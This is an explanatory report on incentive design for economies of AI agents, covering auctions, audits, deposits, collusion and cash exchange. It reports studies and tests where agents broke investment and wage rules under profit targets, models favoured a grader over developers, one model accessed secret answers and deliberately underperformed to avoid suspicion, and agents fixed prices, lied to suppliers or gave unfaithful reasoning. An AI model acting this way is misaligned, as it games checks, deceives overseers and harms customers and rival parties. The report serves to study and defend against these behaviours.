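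An operator that pays several agents to review the same work has this problem too, though it can easily hide their reviews from each other if it controls the ledger. But reviewers who are paid for agreeing could still approve everything. Opentensor describes a payment rule that removes this incentive by paying two reviewers when they agree about the same piece of work and subtracting a penalty when their verdicts on different pieces match.

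One rule pays reviewers a credit each when their verdicts on the same piece of work match, and deducts a credit each when their verdicts on two unrelated pieces match. Suppose half the work is good, and careful reviewers agree about the same piece 90% of the time. Their verdicts on unrelated pieces match about 50% of the time, so they earn an average of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 credits per review. Reviewers who approve everything always match in both cases, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. The rule is less useful if the reviewers are copies of one language model, because they may make the same mistakes.

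### Split bids in the Mirage auction

Mirage shared out time on 148 small wireless sensors at Intel Research. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) describes Mirage's first four months, when 11 research projects bought time with an internal currency. An hourly auction fitted bids into the time still available over the next three days, starting with the highest price per sensor per hour.

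At first everyone could see the competing bids, so some users offered 1 or 2 units when nobody else was bidding. They could have raised their offers when others started bidding, but most people revised a bid at most once. An AI agent could revise its bid every time a rival did.

A more damaging strategy appeared before a conference deadline, when users had booked all three days. New time became available one hour at a time, so someone who wanted 16 hours could start once 16 had opened up, while someone who wanted 32 had to keep waiting, however much they offered. Users responded by asking for less and less time, until winning bids were as short as 2 hours. This could have made longer experiments impossible.

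On 29 March 2005, Ng and colleagues introduced a new auction with secret bids. It also looked further ahead, so short and long bids got their first chance at the same time. By 2 April, a user had found a way around this one too. That user's competitor wanted all 97 sensors of one type for 32 hours.

| Bidder | Sensors | Hours | Total bid | Bid per sensor-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor | 97 | 32 | 1,590 | 0.51 |
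| Attacker, first bid | 40 | 4 | 130 | 0.81 |
| Attacker, second bid | 24 | 4 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Attacker, third bid | 33 | 4 | 1 | 0.01 |

The attacker's first bid won because it had the highest price per sensor-hour. With 40 sensors taken, nobody who needed all 97 could start, so the attacker got the remaining 57 for 6 units. It paid 136 units in total. A single honest bid for the same sensors and hours would have needed more than about 199 units to beat the competitor.

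Secret bids didn't prevent this. Past winning bids were public and the deadline was approaching, so the attacker could guess that everyone else wanted all the sensors. Ng and colleagues proposed limiting each user to one bid at a time, or having the software search for the most valuable combination of bids. They don't mention taking back any sensor time, and hours already used can't be returned.

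These users were researchers who wanted time for their experiments, yet they found a flaw in the repaired auction in only four days. Before using a new auction, an operator could have copies of its own agents attack it in a test system, with instructions to get as much as possible for as little as possible.

### Whether AI agents behave this way

Detailed accounts of AI agents farming payouts in working marketplaces are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from tests. A population can learn to farm even if no agent in it understands credits, as Baum and Durdanovic's population did when the researchers broke the payment rules. If an operator copies whichever agents earn the most, a single agent that farms successfully can spread through the population in the same way.

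Language models can also break rules to reach a target without any selection. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduces EconSafeBench, a set of 828 cases in which agents do jobs such as managing investments and setting wages. The agents act through software tools, so most violations show up in their actions. The eight models tested broke rules in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions.

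In some cases a user asked the agent to break a rule. In others, the agent had only a performance target, and the models still broke rules in 10.1% to 29.5% of their actions. One rule limited how much an agent could invest in a risky asset. All eight models refused every time a user asked them to exceed the limit, but two of them exceeded it in more than 90% of cases when they had only a profit target. An operator that tests agents by telling them to cheat could therefore miss the cheating they would do without being told.

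Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods and raised the target every ten. The table gives the average share of actions that broke the rule.

| Periods | Investment limit | Minimum wage | Either job with a fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11–20 | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 21–30 | 84.0% | 43.8% | 0% |

Violations began when agents could no longer meet the target within the rules. In the last ten periods of the wage job, for example, the target was 2,200 yuan and the legal minimum was 2,320. Three models continued to pay the legal wage. An operator could accidentally create the same pressure by charging agents more rent than they can earn honestly.

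These violations aren't quite exploit farming, since the agents were trying to meet a target in their instructions rather than collect a currency. Newer models may also behave differently. But the matched runs with a fixed target are good evidence that the pressure caused the violations.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a closer parallel to a payout rule. Developers train many models by having an automatic grader score their work, and the paper examines whether a model would follow the grader's preferences over its developers' preferences. It uses versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training.

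They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed for a coding task. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

| | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
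|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

So the later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. The same trend appeared in choices of coding style, though it was weaker and less consistent in some kinds of task. In a separate comparison, a model trained to cheat on tests followed the grader far more than the original model did.

An agent that has learned to please graders may not try to earn credits, because its credit balance is separate from its training score. But if the operator uses earnings to decide how to train its agents, credits become the training score, and the agents learn to exploit flaws in the payout rule.

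Other cases from 2026 involve models attacking the check itself. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about secret tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An operator that looks only for implausibly good results would miss such an agent.

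### Making farming unprofitable

In the bug-report example, suppose that an agent's fakes always pass the automatic check, but that a careful audit always exposes them. The operator audits a random share of reports and cancels the payout and the agent's deposit if it finds a fake. A payout of 10 credits and a cost of 0.1 then require these deposits:

| Share of reports audited | Deposit that removes the profit from faking |
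|---|---|
| 1% | 980 credits |
| 5% | 188 credits |
| 20% | 39.5 credits |
| 50% | 9.8 credits |

Rare audits save work, but few agents could afford 980 credits for a 10-credit job, and one mistaken audit could ruin an honest agent. Auditing a fifth of the reports is probably more practical, at least for newcomers.

Deposits work best when the operator can prove that an agent cheated. Tendermint, a system that lets the computers running a blockchain (validators) agree on its contents, destroys part of a validator's deposit for provable offences, mainly signing two conflicting versions, according to *SoK* (2026). It is much harder to punish an agent fairly for a vague or badly written bug report. A deposit may also fail to deter an agent that could collect a large enough bribe. *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?* (2023) proves that validators do best by reporting truthfully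 under certain conditions, one of which is a known limit on what they could gain elsewhere by lying.

Audits are easiest when the auditor can repeat the work. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), a design for training a model on many participants' machines, has validators rerun part of a randomly assigned participant's training and compare the results. Random assignment is meant to keep participants from behaving well only while a validator is watching. Research reports and software designs have no single correct result to reproduce, so auditing them requires judgement.

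Delayed payment helps only if someone discovers the problem before the delay ends. Steemit waited seven days before paying authors, but its rules allowed self-voting, so nobody had a reason to stop those payments. A seven-day delay on loyalty points in EVE Online would have blocked about half the points from a scheme that ran for two weeks at a steady rate. Delays also leave honest agents short of credits, so they have to borrow more.

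A cap on new payouts limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. If a faucet normally creates 10,000 credits a day and the operator caps it at 15,000, two weeks of farming can add at most 70,000 extra credits. The cap has to apply to the whole faucet, because an agent can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. Steemit's daily pool was such a cap, and it prevented self-voters from creating extra tokens, but every token they took came out of other authors' rewards. An operator could instead pause a faucet that reaches its cap until someone has checked the claims.

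Self-dealing is also pointless when the buyer pays from its own balance, since an agent that hires itself only moves credits between its accounts. The operator can then limit new credits to results it has checked itself. In the bug-report example, it could require a test that fails on the current code and passes after a fix, which makes an invented bug much harder to pass off as real. An agent might still plant a real bug and report it later, so the operator shouldn't pay agents for finding bugs in code that they or their other accounts wrote.

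## How agents fix prices, trade in rings or undercut each other to collapse

Deposits, audits and bankruptcy each apply to one agent at a time, so a group that shares its gains and losses can evade them. Suppose an analyst buys documents from an honest searcher for 5 credits and sells the facts it extracts to a writer. An honest writer would pay 8, but this one is secretly the analyst's partner, so it pays 50 and then collects the operator's reward of 10.

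| | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 5 to the searcher | 50 from the writer | 45 |
| Writer | 50 to the analyst | 10 from the operator | −40 |
| Both together | 5 to outsiders | 10 from outsiders | 5 |

The writer seems to be going bankrupt, but the analyst can send it 40 credits afterward. Until it does, the analyst appears to have earned 45 credits on a step that normally earns 3, so an operator that copies its richest agents may copy the analyst.

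The payment of 50 makes no difference to the pair's combined balance. *Economy of Minds* works this out for a group of any size:

change in the group's credits = rewards its members collect + bids they receive from outsiders − bids they pay to outsiders or the house

A lone agent that always bids more than it gets back eventually goes bankrupt. The paper proves that every member of a group goes bankrupt if each subgroup that might survive loses credits to outsiders on average. It isn't enough for the group as a whole to lose credits. Suppose a ring of three loses 1 credit per task, because one member loses 3 to outsiders while the other two gain 2 between them. That member goes bankrupt, and the other two make a profit.

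The paper has no experiment with colluding agents. A group's outside income also doesn't reveal whether it is cheating, since an honest team that does good work earns credits from outside too. But the result explains why fining a single member may achieve little. Its partners can pay the fine as long as the group is making money overall.

### Wash trading

In wash trading, partners buy from each other only to create the appearance of business. Suppose an operator tries to increase trade by paying sellers a 1% reward on every sale. Two agents pay each other 100 credits for nothing. Each ends up with its original balance plus 1 credit from the operator. They can repeat this with the same 100 credits, and 1,000 cycles a day would earn them 2,000 credits together.

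Each cycle involves 200 credits of sales, so if the operator also charges a fee on sales, the pair's gain is

200 × (reward rate − fee rate)

With a 1.5% fee, the pair loses 1 credit per cycle. But honest agents pay the fee too, so an honest sale also costs more in fees than it earns in rewards. If the ledger can't tell real sales from fake ones, no combination of rates can encourage the real ones and discourage the fake ones, so the operator would do better to drop the reward.

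A fee may not stop wash trading if a long sales record helps agents win jobs. With a 2% fee and the 1% reward, five cycles cost the pair 10 credits and give each agent five extra sales. If that record wins one of them the bug-fix job from the start of this report, the job's profit of 35 credits more than covers the cost of the fake sales. Counting different customers instead of sales would make this harder, as long as the operator can tell which accounts belong together.

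### Forms of collusion

Other groups make real trades but distort the prices.

| Form | Example | Needs messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | Two testing agents agree to charge at least 25 credits | Yes |
| Tacit price coordination | Each charges 25 because it expects the other to match any cut | No |
| Bid suppression | Three writers want the same facts, but two of them bid 0 | Not always |
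| Market division | One agent tests only Python code and the other only Java | Not always |

High selling prices hurt customers, while suppressed bids can bankrupt suppliers, just as a lone buyer can.

### Cartels arranged by message

Language models have formed cartels without anyone telling them to. In simulations from the forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could message each other. Every model tested used the messages to negotiate and enforce price floors.

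Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs a longer competition called Vending-Bench Arena. Futurism reports that each model manages its own vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. The models can email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five games between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one game, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered presenting an agreement as "market stabilization".

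In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance could explain some of that gap. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents. Even after adjusting for this, it tried to coordinate more than twice as often as Opus 4.8.

Another game shows how easily a cartel can break down. The models all bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, recounting a TechCrunch report). It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller, so the agreement was useful to it mainly for keeping its rivals' prices high.

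These habits can change from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. Opus 5.5 faced different rivals, but its repeated refusals suggest that the model itself had changed. None of the three newer models colluded, although all three lied to their suppliers. Operators should therefore repeat any test for collusion when they upgrade their agents, and shouldn't treat a good result as evidence that the agents are honest in other ways.

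### High prices without messages

Sellers can also keep prices high without agreeing to anything. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studies a market where four sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. If they compete, they charge 1.33 and each earns 0.08 per round. They would earn the most as a group by charging 2.05, which would give each 0.20.

A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, which is 0.14 more than before the cut. But if the others respond by returning to the competitive price, it earns 0.12 less than before the cut in every later round, so after two of those rounds it has lost more than it gained. This threat can keep prices high if sellers notice each other's price cuts and expect to keep meeting.

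In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested GPT-4 agents in a version of this market with two sellers. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit. The agents could see recent results and leave themselves short notes, but not send messages. Lee recounts that, over 300 rounds, the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the instructions affected how high prices went, and the agents' notes suggested that they were trying to avoid a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that earlier pricing programs could also learn to charge more than the competitive price, but often only after long training.

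Lee gave all four sellers the same model and ran each market 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The models were the cheapest from each company, with reasoning at its lowest setting. The table shows how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers captured, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the most they could earn as a group.

| Model used by all four sellers | Share of the possible gain |
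|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

Agents can coordinate without communicating even when they aren't copies of one model. Lee's mixed-model markets as a whole were not significantly less collusive than the single-model ones. Markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets of the same models. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

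In the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini did the most to raise prices, but its rivals charged a few cents less and took more customers. An operator that fined whichever agent raised its price first would therefore miss the agents that profited most.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) changed other features of the market in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their agents used the open model DeepSeek-R1, with instructions that set how far ahead each agent tried to maximise profit. The researchers call agents with a long horizon "patient".

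| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one using a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The rise with three sellers is surprising, but extra sellers usually lower the competitive price, which leaves more room to raise prices above it. In Lee's version of the market, the best price for the sellers as a group is about 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four. Keppo and colleagues found that three agents took much longer than two to settle on a price.

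In Keppo and colleagues' study, collusion fell a lot with four sellers and nearly disappeared with five. But Lee's Claude and Gemini markets were still highly collusive with four sellers, so an operator can't rely on a fixed number of sellers to keep prices competitive.

Agents can also divide a market without exchanging messages. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to produce and ended up specialising in different ones. According to Lee, there were two firms and two goods, and each firm withdrew from the good that its rival could make more cheaply.

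That sort of specialisation is also efficient, since the firm with the lower cost makes each good. An operator would see the same pattern if one agent was better at testing Python and another at testing Java. The warning sign would be each agent raising its price after the other left its market.

### Price wars that bankrupt the sellers

Agents can also compete so hard that they destroy the market. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated five firms selling the same good for 365 days. Each firm paid $1 per unit and $2 a day in overhead. About 30 customers arrived each day, looked at a few randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest. A firm that ran out of cash left the market for good.

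| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

In the table, each customer compared three firms. With Gemini, firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost and most failed. The survivor then had no competition and raised its price. Customers paid low prices for a while, then much higher ones than in the market where every firm survived.

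The simulation also took 5% of each firm's cash every day, which would halve an untouched reserve in two weeks. Every run used the same rate, so it isn't clear how many firms would have survived without this tax. If an operator uses decay as a sink, a price war will probably bankrupt its agents sooner.

Karten and colleagues then told some firms to keep their prices above cost even when rivals cut theirs. These "stabilizing firms" also reviewed their own most successful days. When customers saw only one firm each, three stabilizing firms out of five kept bankruptcies between 13% and 20%. When customers compared three firms, more than 80% of Gemini and GPT firms still failed with three stabilizing firms, and Gemini bankruptcies fell to 7% only when all five were stabilizing firms. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% failed even when every firm was a stabilizing firm.

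Training worked better than instructions. Reinforcement learning on Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, in 32-day episodes raised firm survival from 21% to 87%, and prices settled near $2. Survival among untrained firms in the same markets also rose, from 0% to 68%.

The training curriculum reduced the number of stabilizing firms as survival improved. In the hardest stage the paper describes reaching, every market still had at least three of them, so the results are weak evidence that a single trained firm could prevent a price war. The opponents were also fixed copies of the original model, which couldn't learn to exploit a firm that refused to match their prices.

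A simpler option for an operator of internal agents is to reject offers below cost. The operator sells the agents their computing time, so it knows roughly what each job costs them. If testing a patch uses 5 credits of computing time, the operator can reject any offer to do it for less. That would prevent the worst price wars without asking agents to keep their prices up together, which is uncomfortably close to teaching them to form a cartel.

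### One seller behind many listings

The second market in *Agent Bazaar* had 12 used-car sellers and 12 buyers. One dishonest agent controlled several of the sellers as Sybil identities and advertised poor cars as good ones. Buyers could see a seller's reputation but not the car's true quality. When an identity's reputation fell below 0.3, the agent replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8.

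Fewer than 5% of buyers' spending went to false sellers when there were three of them, and between 10% and 17% when there were nine, depending on the buyers' model. Buyers were therefore fairly good at avoiding fraud, but they also bought less. Bids fell from about 10 per round to 6, partly because only three honest sellers were left.

Telling buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller reputation cut the false sellers' share of revenue by about 30% when those sellers made up half the market. Reinforcement learning raised buyers' detection rate for false sellers only from 88% to 92%. The trained buyer also bought honest cars only 17% to 33% of the time, so it may have avoided some fraud by being cautious. The starting reputation of 0.8 seems to be the more serious flaw, because it made a new identity look more trustworthy than one with a bad record. An operator could start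 newcomers with a low reputation, though honest newcomers would then struggle to find buyers.

Karten and colleagues combine the results of both markets into a single score. Their trained model scored 0.79, compared with 0.47 before training, 0.60 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT-5.4. Its first place is less informative than the change in survival, because they trained it on much the same things that the score measures. Among the models they did not train, size was a poor predictor of the score, since a model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.57 and one with 405 billion scored 0.18.

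### When high prices are not evidence of collusion

Prices can be too high even for the sellers. In Lee's markets run entirely by GPT-5 nano, prices drifted above the level that would have earned the group the most, and they never settled. Under Lee's demand formula, if all four sellers charged 3, each would earn 0.03 per round, less than half of what it would earn by competing. Agents that coordinated to make money wouldn't set prices this high. An operator who looked only at prices would have ranked these sellers as the worst colluders, though they gained nothing from the high prices.

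High prices can also follow a price war, as they did in *Agent Bazaar*, where only one firm survived and so could not have been colluding. A price above the cost of a unit may also just cover other expenses. If the 30 daily customers in *Agent Bazaar* were divided equally among five firms, each firm would sell six units a day, and overhead would add 33 cents to the cost of each unit. Each firm would have to charge at least $1.33 to break even, before the tax on its cash.

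Identical prices are weak evidence of collusion too, because copies of one model may choose the same price just by reasoning the same way. A better test is to have one agent undercut the others and see how they respond. Lee notes that in early research, simpler pricing programs punished a price cut and later returned to the high price, which economists regard as a sign of tacit collusion. Other researchers argue that some programs charged high prices only because they hadn't tried enough lower ones. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini responded to only about one in five new price cuts, so its high prices may be due more to habit than to any threat of punishment.

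Reading the agents' reasoning isn't enough to tell whether they are colluding. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models in markets with two or three sellers and checked whether their written reasoning matched their behaviour. The most collusive model openly stated its intention to cooperate, but its explanations didn't accurately reflect how it set prices. The model with the most accurate explanations also kept prices above the competitive level. An operator that searches for suspicious reasoning could therefore miss some collusion, and an honest explanation doesn't mean that prices are competitive.

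### What makes collusion harder

**Sealed bids** hide prices from rivals, and agents can't punish a price cut they don't see. In an experiment by Keppo and colleagues, giving one agent less data about past prices reduced the price increase from 22% to 7%. Only one of the two agents had less data, so the effect of hiding prices from both is less certain. Agents may also be able to infer a rival's price cut from a drop in their own sales.

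Sealed bids won't stop agents from making an agreement beforehand, but they make it harder for the agents to check whether everyone is keeping to it. The operator should also hide the winning bids for a while, because publishing them would reveal who broke the agreement. The operator can still keep every bid in the ledger for its own use.

Preventing competing bidders from contacting each other should block the most direct route to a cartel, since the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena formed by email. Two agents bidding for the same job usually don't need to talk, though agents working together on a task do. This restriction would have had no effect in the experiments of Fish, Lee or Keppo and their colleagues, where agents kept prices high without any messages.

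Lee's results offer little evidence that mixing models from several companies reduces collusion. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Giving agents different time horizons looks more promising, since pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one roughly halved the price increase. But short-sighted agents have less reason to save credits or protect their reputation, which might create a new problem for the operator.

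**New entrants.** In *Economy of Minds*, every newcomer must slightly outbid its rivals, which should gradually undo bid suppression. If the incumbents have kept bids at 1 for a step worth 8, and each newcomer raises the price by at most 0.5, it takes at least 13 newcomers to bring the price back to 7.5. A newcomer that sets its own price might instead see that high prices are profitable and charge the same.

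The operator could also add a seller that other agents can't persuade to raise its price, such as a simple program with a fixed price. Keppo and colleagues tested something similar by pairing a patient language-model agent with an older type of learning program whose strategy they had frozen. Prices were 2% above the competitive level, compared with 8% when the program could keep learning. If a test costs 5 credits of computing time, the operator could sell a basic test for 8. Other agents could then charge more only if their tests were better, but they might all settle just below 8, so the operator has to choose that price carefully.

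Telling agents not to collude is easy but unreliable. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to such instructions. But in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a ban in the instructions didn't reduce collusion, while a separate system that enforced the rules did.

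## What happens when internal credits can be exchanged for real money

In a closed system, a cartel or anyone who repeatedly uses an exploit gains only what credits can buy there, mostly computing time and other agents' work. If someone will pay dollars for the credits, they can spend their gains on anything sold for dollars, and people outside the system also have a reason to want the credits.

An operator can keep its credits closed, sell them without buying them back, run an exchange, or let anyone trade them.

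| Arrangement | What enters | What leaves | Who bears a fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | The operator's own computing time | Finished work | Agents, whose credits buy less |
| Purchase only | Customers' money | Finished work and computing time | Customers with unspent credits |
| Operator-run exchange | Money from buyers | Money to sellers | The operator if it promises a rate, otherwise whoever holds credits |
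| Free trade | Money from anyone, including speculators | Money to anyone | Whoever holds credits |

Promising a fixed rate is the riskiest choice for the operator. If agents hold 250,000 credits and the operator has promised 5 cents for each, it could have to pay out $12,500. A faulty rule that creates another 100,000 credits could add $5,000 to that. The operator of a closed system could cancel the extra credits, but here someone may already have exchanged them for cash. With a floating rate, the operator owes nothing, and the extra credits slightly reduce the value of everyone's holdings instead.

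Selling credits without buying them back avoids that debt but doesn't prevent fraud. A thief with a stolen card could buy 1,000 credits for $50 and spend them on computing time. The card company would later take back the $50, and the operator would have no way to recover the computing time.

### How a cash price changes behaviour

In the scrip model of Kash and colleagues, agents stop working at a threshold balance because each extra credit is worth less to them. A cash price puts a floor under that value. An agent now works for another credit whenever

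*α* ≤ the larger of *p* and *γ* × E[*d*^*J*]

where *α* is the cost of doing the job, *p* is the cash price of a credit, and the last term is what the credit is worth if the agent keeps it to spend later. If a job costs 3 cents of computing time and a credit sells for 5 cents, the agent makes 2 cents however many credits it already has.

So a large supply of credits no longer makes agents stop working, as long as the cash price stays above 3 cents. But cheating also loses its natural limit, because agents can sell credits they can't use. The agent that farmed bug reports in an earlier example could gain 4,900 credits a day. In a closed system, those would buy 490 hours of computing time, probably more than it could use. At 5 cents a credit, it could sell them for $245.

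An AI agent usually has no use for dollars, so the cash price of credits matters to whoever controls the agent, who could be its owner, an employee with access to the ledger, or an attacker who has learned to trick agents into sending credits. For an operator that owns all its agents, theft is probably the main new danger.

Blizzard tried to run a cash market itself in Diablo III, where players get equipment by killing monsters. Soon after the game came out in 2012, players could sell that equipment in two auction houses, one for gold and one for real money. Blizzard hoped this would reduce fraud in unofficial sales. It charged $1 per piece of equipment and 15% of the remainder to send the money to an outside account, so a player who sold a sword for $10 could receive $7.65.

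Jay Wilson, who had directed the game, said at a conference in 2013 that Blizzard had expected few players to use the auction houses. Nearly all players did, and about half used them regularly. Buying equipment was so much easier than finding it that players had less reason to fight monsters. Blizzard gave this as its reason for closing both auction houses in March 2014.

Real money wasn't the only cause, and Wilson thought the gold auction house had done more damage because more people used it. The problem is also less serious for an operator of AI agents. A game becomes pointless if players buy everything, but an operator wants a good result at a low cost and has no reason to care whether an agent made it or bought it.

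### Gold farming and official tokens

Most game companies ban sales for real money, but people make them anyway. Gold farming means playing a game to collect its currency and sell it for cash. Estimates of its size are rough. The New York Times estimated in 2005 that China had more than 100,000 full-time gold farmers. Richard Heeks, who studies technology in developing countries, used data from 2005 and 2006 to estimate that over 150,000 people worldwide did this work for an average of $145 a month. He valued the market at $200 million a year or more, while other estimates from the period ranged from $300 million to $900 million. Heeks's figures for workers and pay imply $261 million a year in earnings alone, so the market was probably well above his minimum.

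Some companies responded by giving players a legal way to buy gold. Blizzard introduced the World of Warcraft Token in 2015. One player pays Blizzard $20 for a token and sells it in the game for gold. The initial price in North America was 30,000 gold. The player who buys the token can exchange it for 30 days of playing time, which would otherwise cost $15. Blizzard keeps the $20, and the game's money supply doesn't change because the gold only moves from one player to another. EVE Online has had a similar item, called PLEX, since 2008. An operator could copy this by selling vouchers for computing time, which customers could resell to agents for credits.

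Tokens compete with gold farmers for buyers, but they offer nothing to a seller who wants cash. PLEX was already on sale when EBank's chief executive sold his stolen ISK for about $5,000. RuneScape, another fantasy game, has had such a token since 2013, and its publisher had banned players from selling the game's currency for real money. During Venezuela's economic crisis, many people there still farmed currency in RuneScape and other online games, often earning more than salaried workers. When power cuts in 2019 stopped them from logging in, goods became scarce in RuneScape.

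Second Life's Linden dollar is one of the few internal currencies that people can openly cash out. Linden Lab runs an exchange where users trade it for US dollars, and the rate has stayed near 250 Linden dollars to the US dollar for most of the time since 2007. When demand is strong, Linden Lab creates more Linden dollars and sells them there to keep the price from rising. A fall is harder to stop, because Linden Lab then has to collect more Linden dollars in fees or create fewer. It doesn't promise to buy the currency back, so users bear the loss if buyers disappear. Cutting payouts failed to stop such a fall in Axie Infinity, whose token traded freely. Even a steady exchange rate didn't protect the depositors of Ginko Financial, which had promised them more Linden dollars than it could pay.

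### When a limit on exchange holds

A separate currency for agents can only be a partial barrier, because a fully sealed economy would be useless. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest letting companies exchange ordinary money for a computing budget, or agents' currency for a budget to act in the outside world, possibly with human oversight of the exchange.

The best argument for a separate currency is that it lets people oversee exchanges into real money. Nobody can review thousands of payments a minute between agents, but the operator can keep exchanges few and slow enough to review. Suppose the operator exchanges at most 5,000 credits a day at 5 cents each and holds every request for a day. An exploit that creates a million credits can then cost the operator at most $250 a day, and someone has a day to notice it before the first payment.

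However, Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single actor controls how permeable an economy is. This is less of a problem when one operator owns every agent, because there are no outside owners to make private deals. When the agents belong to different companies, those companies can pay each other outside the internal credit system.

Suppose the operator sells 1,000 credits for $50 and never buys any back. A company with spare credits offers 1,000 of them to another company for $35. The buyer sends the $35 by bank transfer. The seller's agent then transfers the credits by buying a worthless report from the buyer's agent for 1,000 credits, so the ledger shows what looks like an ordinary purchase.

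The buyer saves $15 but risks a penalty. If the operator catches 2% of such deals and closes an account worth $1,000 each time, the expected loss is $20, so buying at the official price is better. If the operator catches only 1%, the expected loss is $10 and the private deal is better. The seller has no official way to get cash, so it has a reason to keep lowering its price until someone accepts.

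Blocking transfers of credits works better than banning their sale, but it also blocks honest transfers. In early 2008, RuneScape's publisher, Jagex, stopped players from making trades in which one side gave much more than the other. Gold farmers, who sell game gold for real money, deliver it through such trades, so the restriction hurt them, but it also stopped players from giving large gifts to their friends. Jagex lifted the restriction in 2011 after players voted to bring back free trade.

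Such a rule would be harder to apply to AI agents' work, because a report has no standard price. The operator could instead require agents to offer large jobs to every qualified bidder. Then a company trying to sell credits through a fake job couldn't be sure that its partner would win the bid. Companies could still sell whole accounts, so the operator would also have to watch for changes of ownership.

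Limits on exchange therefore look fairly reliable inside one organisation. In a marketplace with many owners, they will probably hold only if the official price is close to what credits are worth to buyers, or if private deals are risky enough to deter them.

### How agents pay each other in late 2026

Public payment systems for agents have mostly used stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value (usually one US dollar), instead of a separate currency. On June 30, 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace where agents can work for people and for each other. The agents earn the stablecoins USDT or USDG, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026).

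Complex jobs on OKX use escrow, which sets the payment aside until the work is done, while standardised services charge for each call. An agent uses the same identity for both, so its reputation carries over. OKX's *Features & Services* also describes batches of very small payments and pay-as-you-go billing for long-running services. The marketplace is still young. Castro (2026) reports in *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers* that it opened to developers after a trial with 50 service providers.

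OKX built its payment system on two open standards, x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP). Coinbase and Cloudflare developed x402, which makes payment part of an ordinary web request. An agent requests something, such as a page of data, and the server replies with a price. The agent resends the request with signed permission to take the money. A go-between called a facilitator checks the signature, records the transfer on a blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

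MPP, from the payments company Stripe and its partner Tempo, supports both ordinary money and cryptocurrency, and Visa wrote its rules for card payments (Weiss, 2026, *Stripe-backed crypto startup Tempo releases AI payments protocol, launches blockchain*). *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes two other standards. Google's AP2 checks that a user authorised an agent's purchase, and ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets people buy from a merchant while talking to an assistant.

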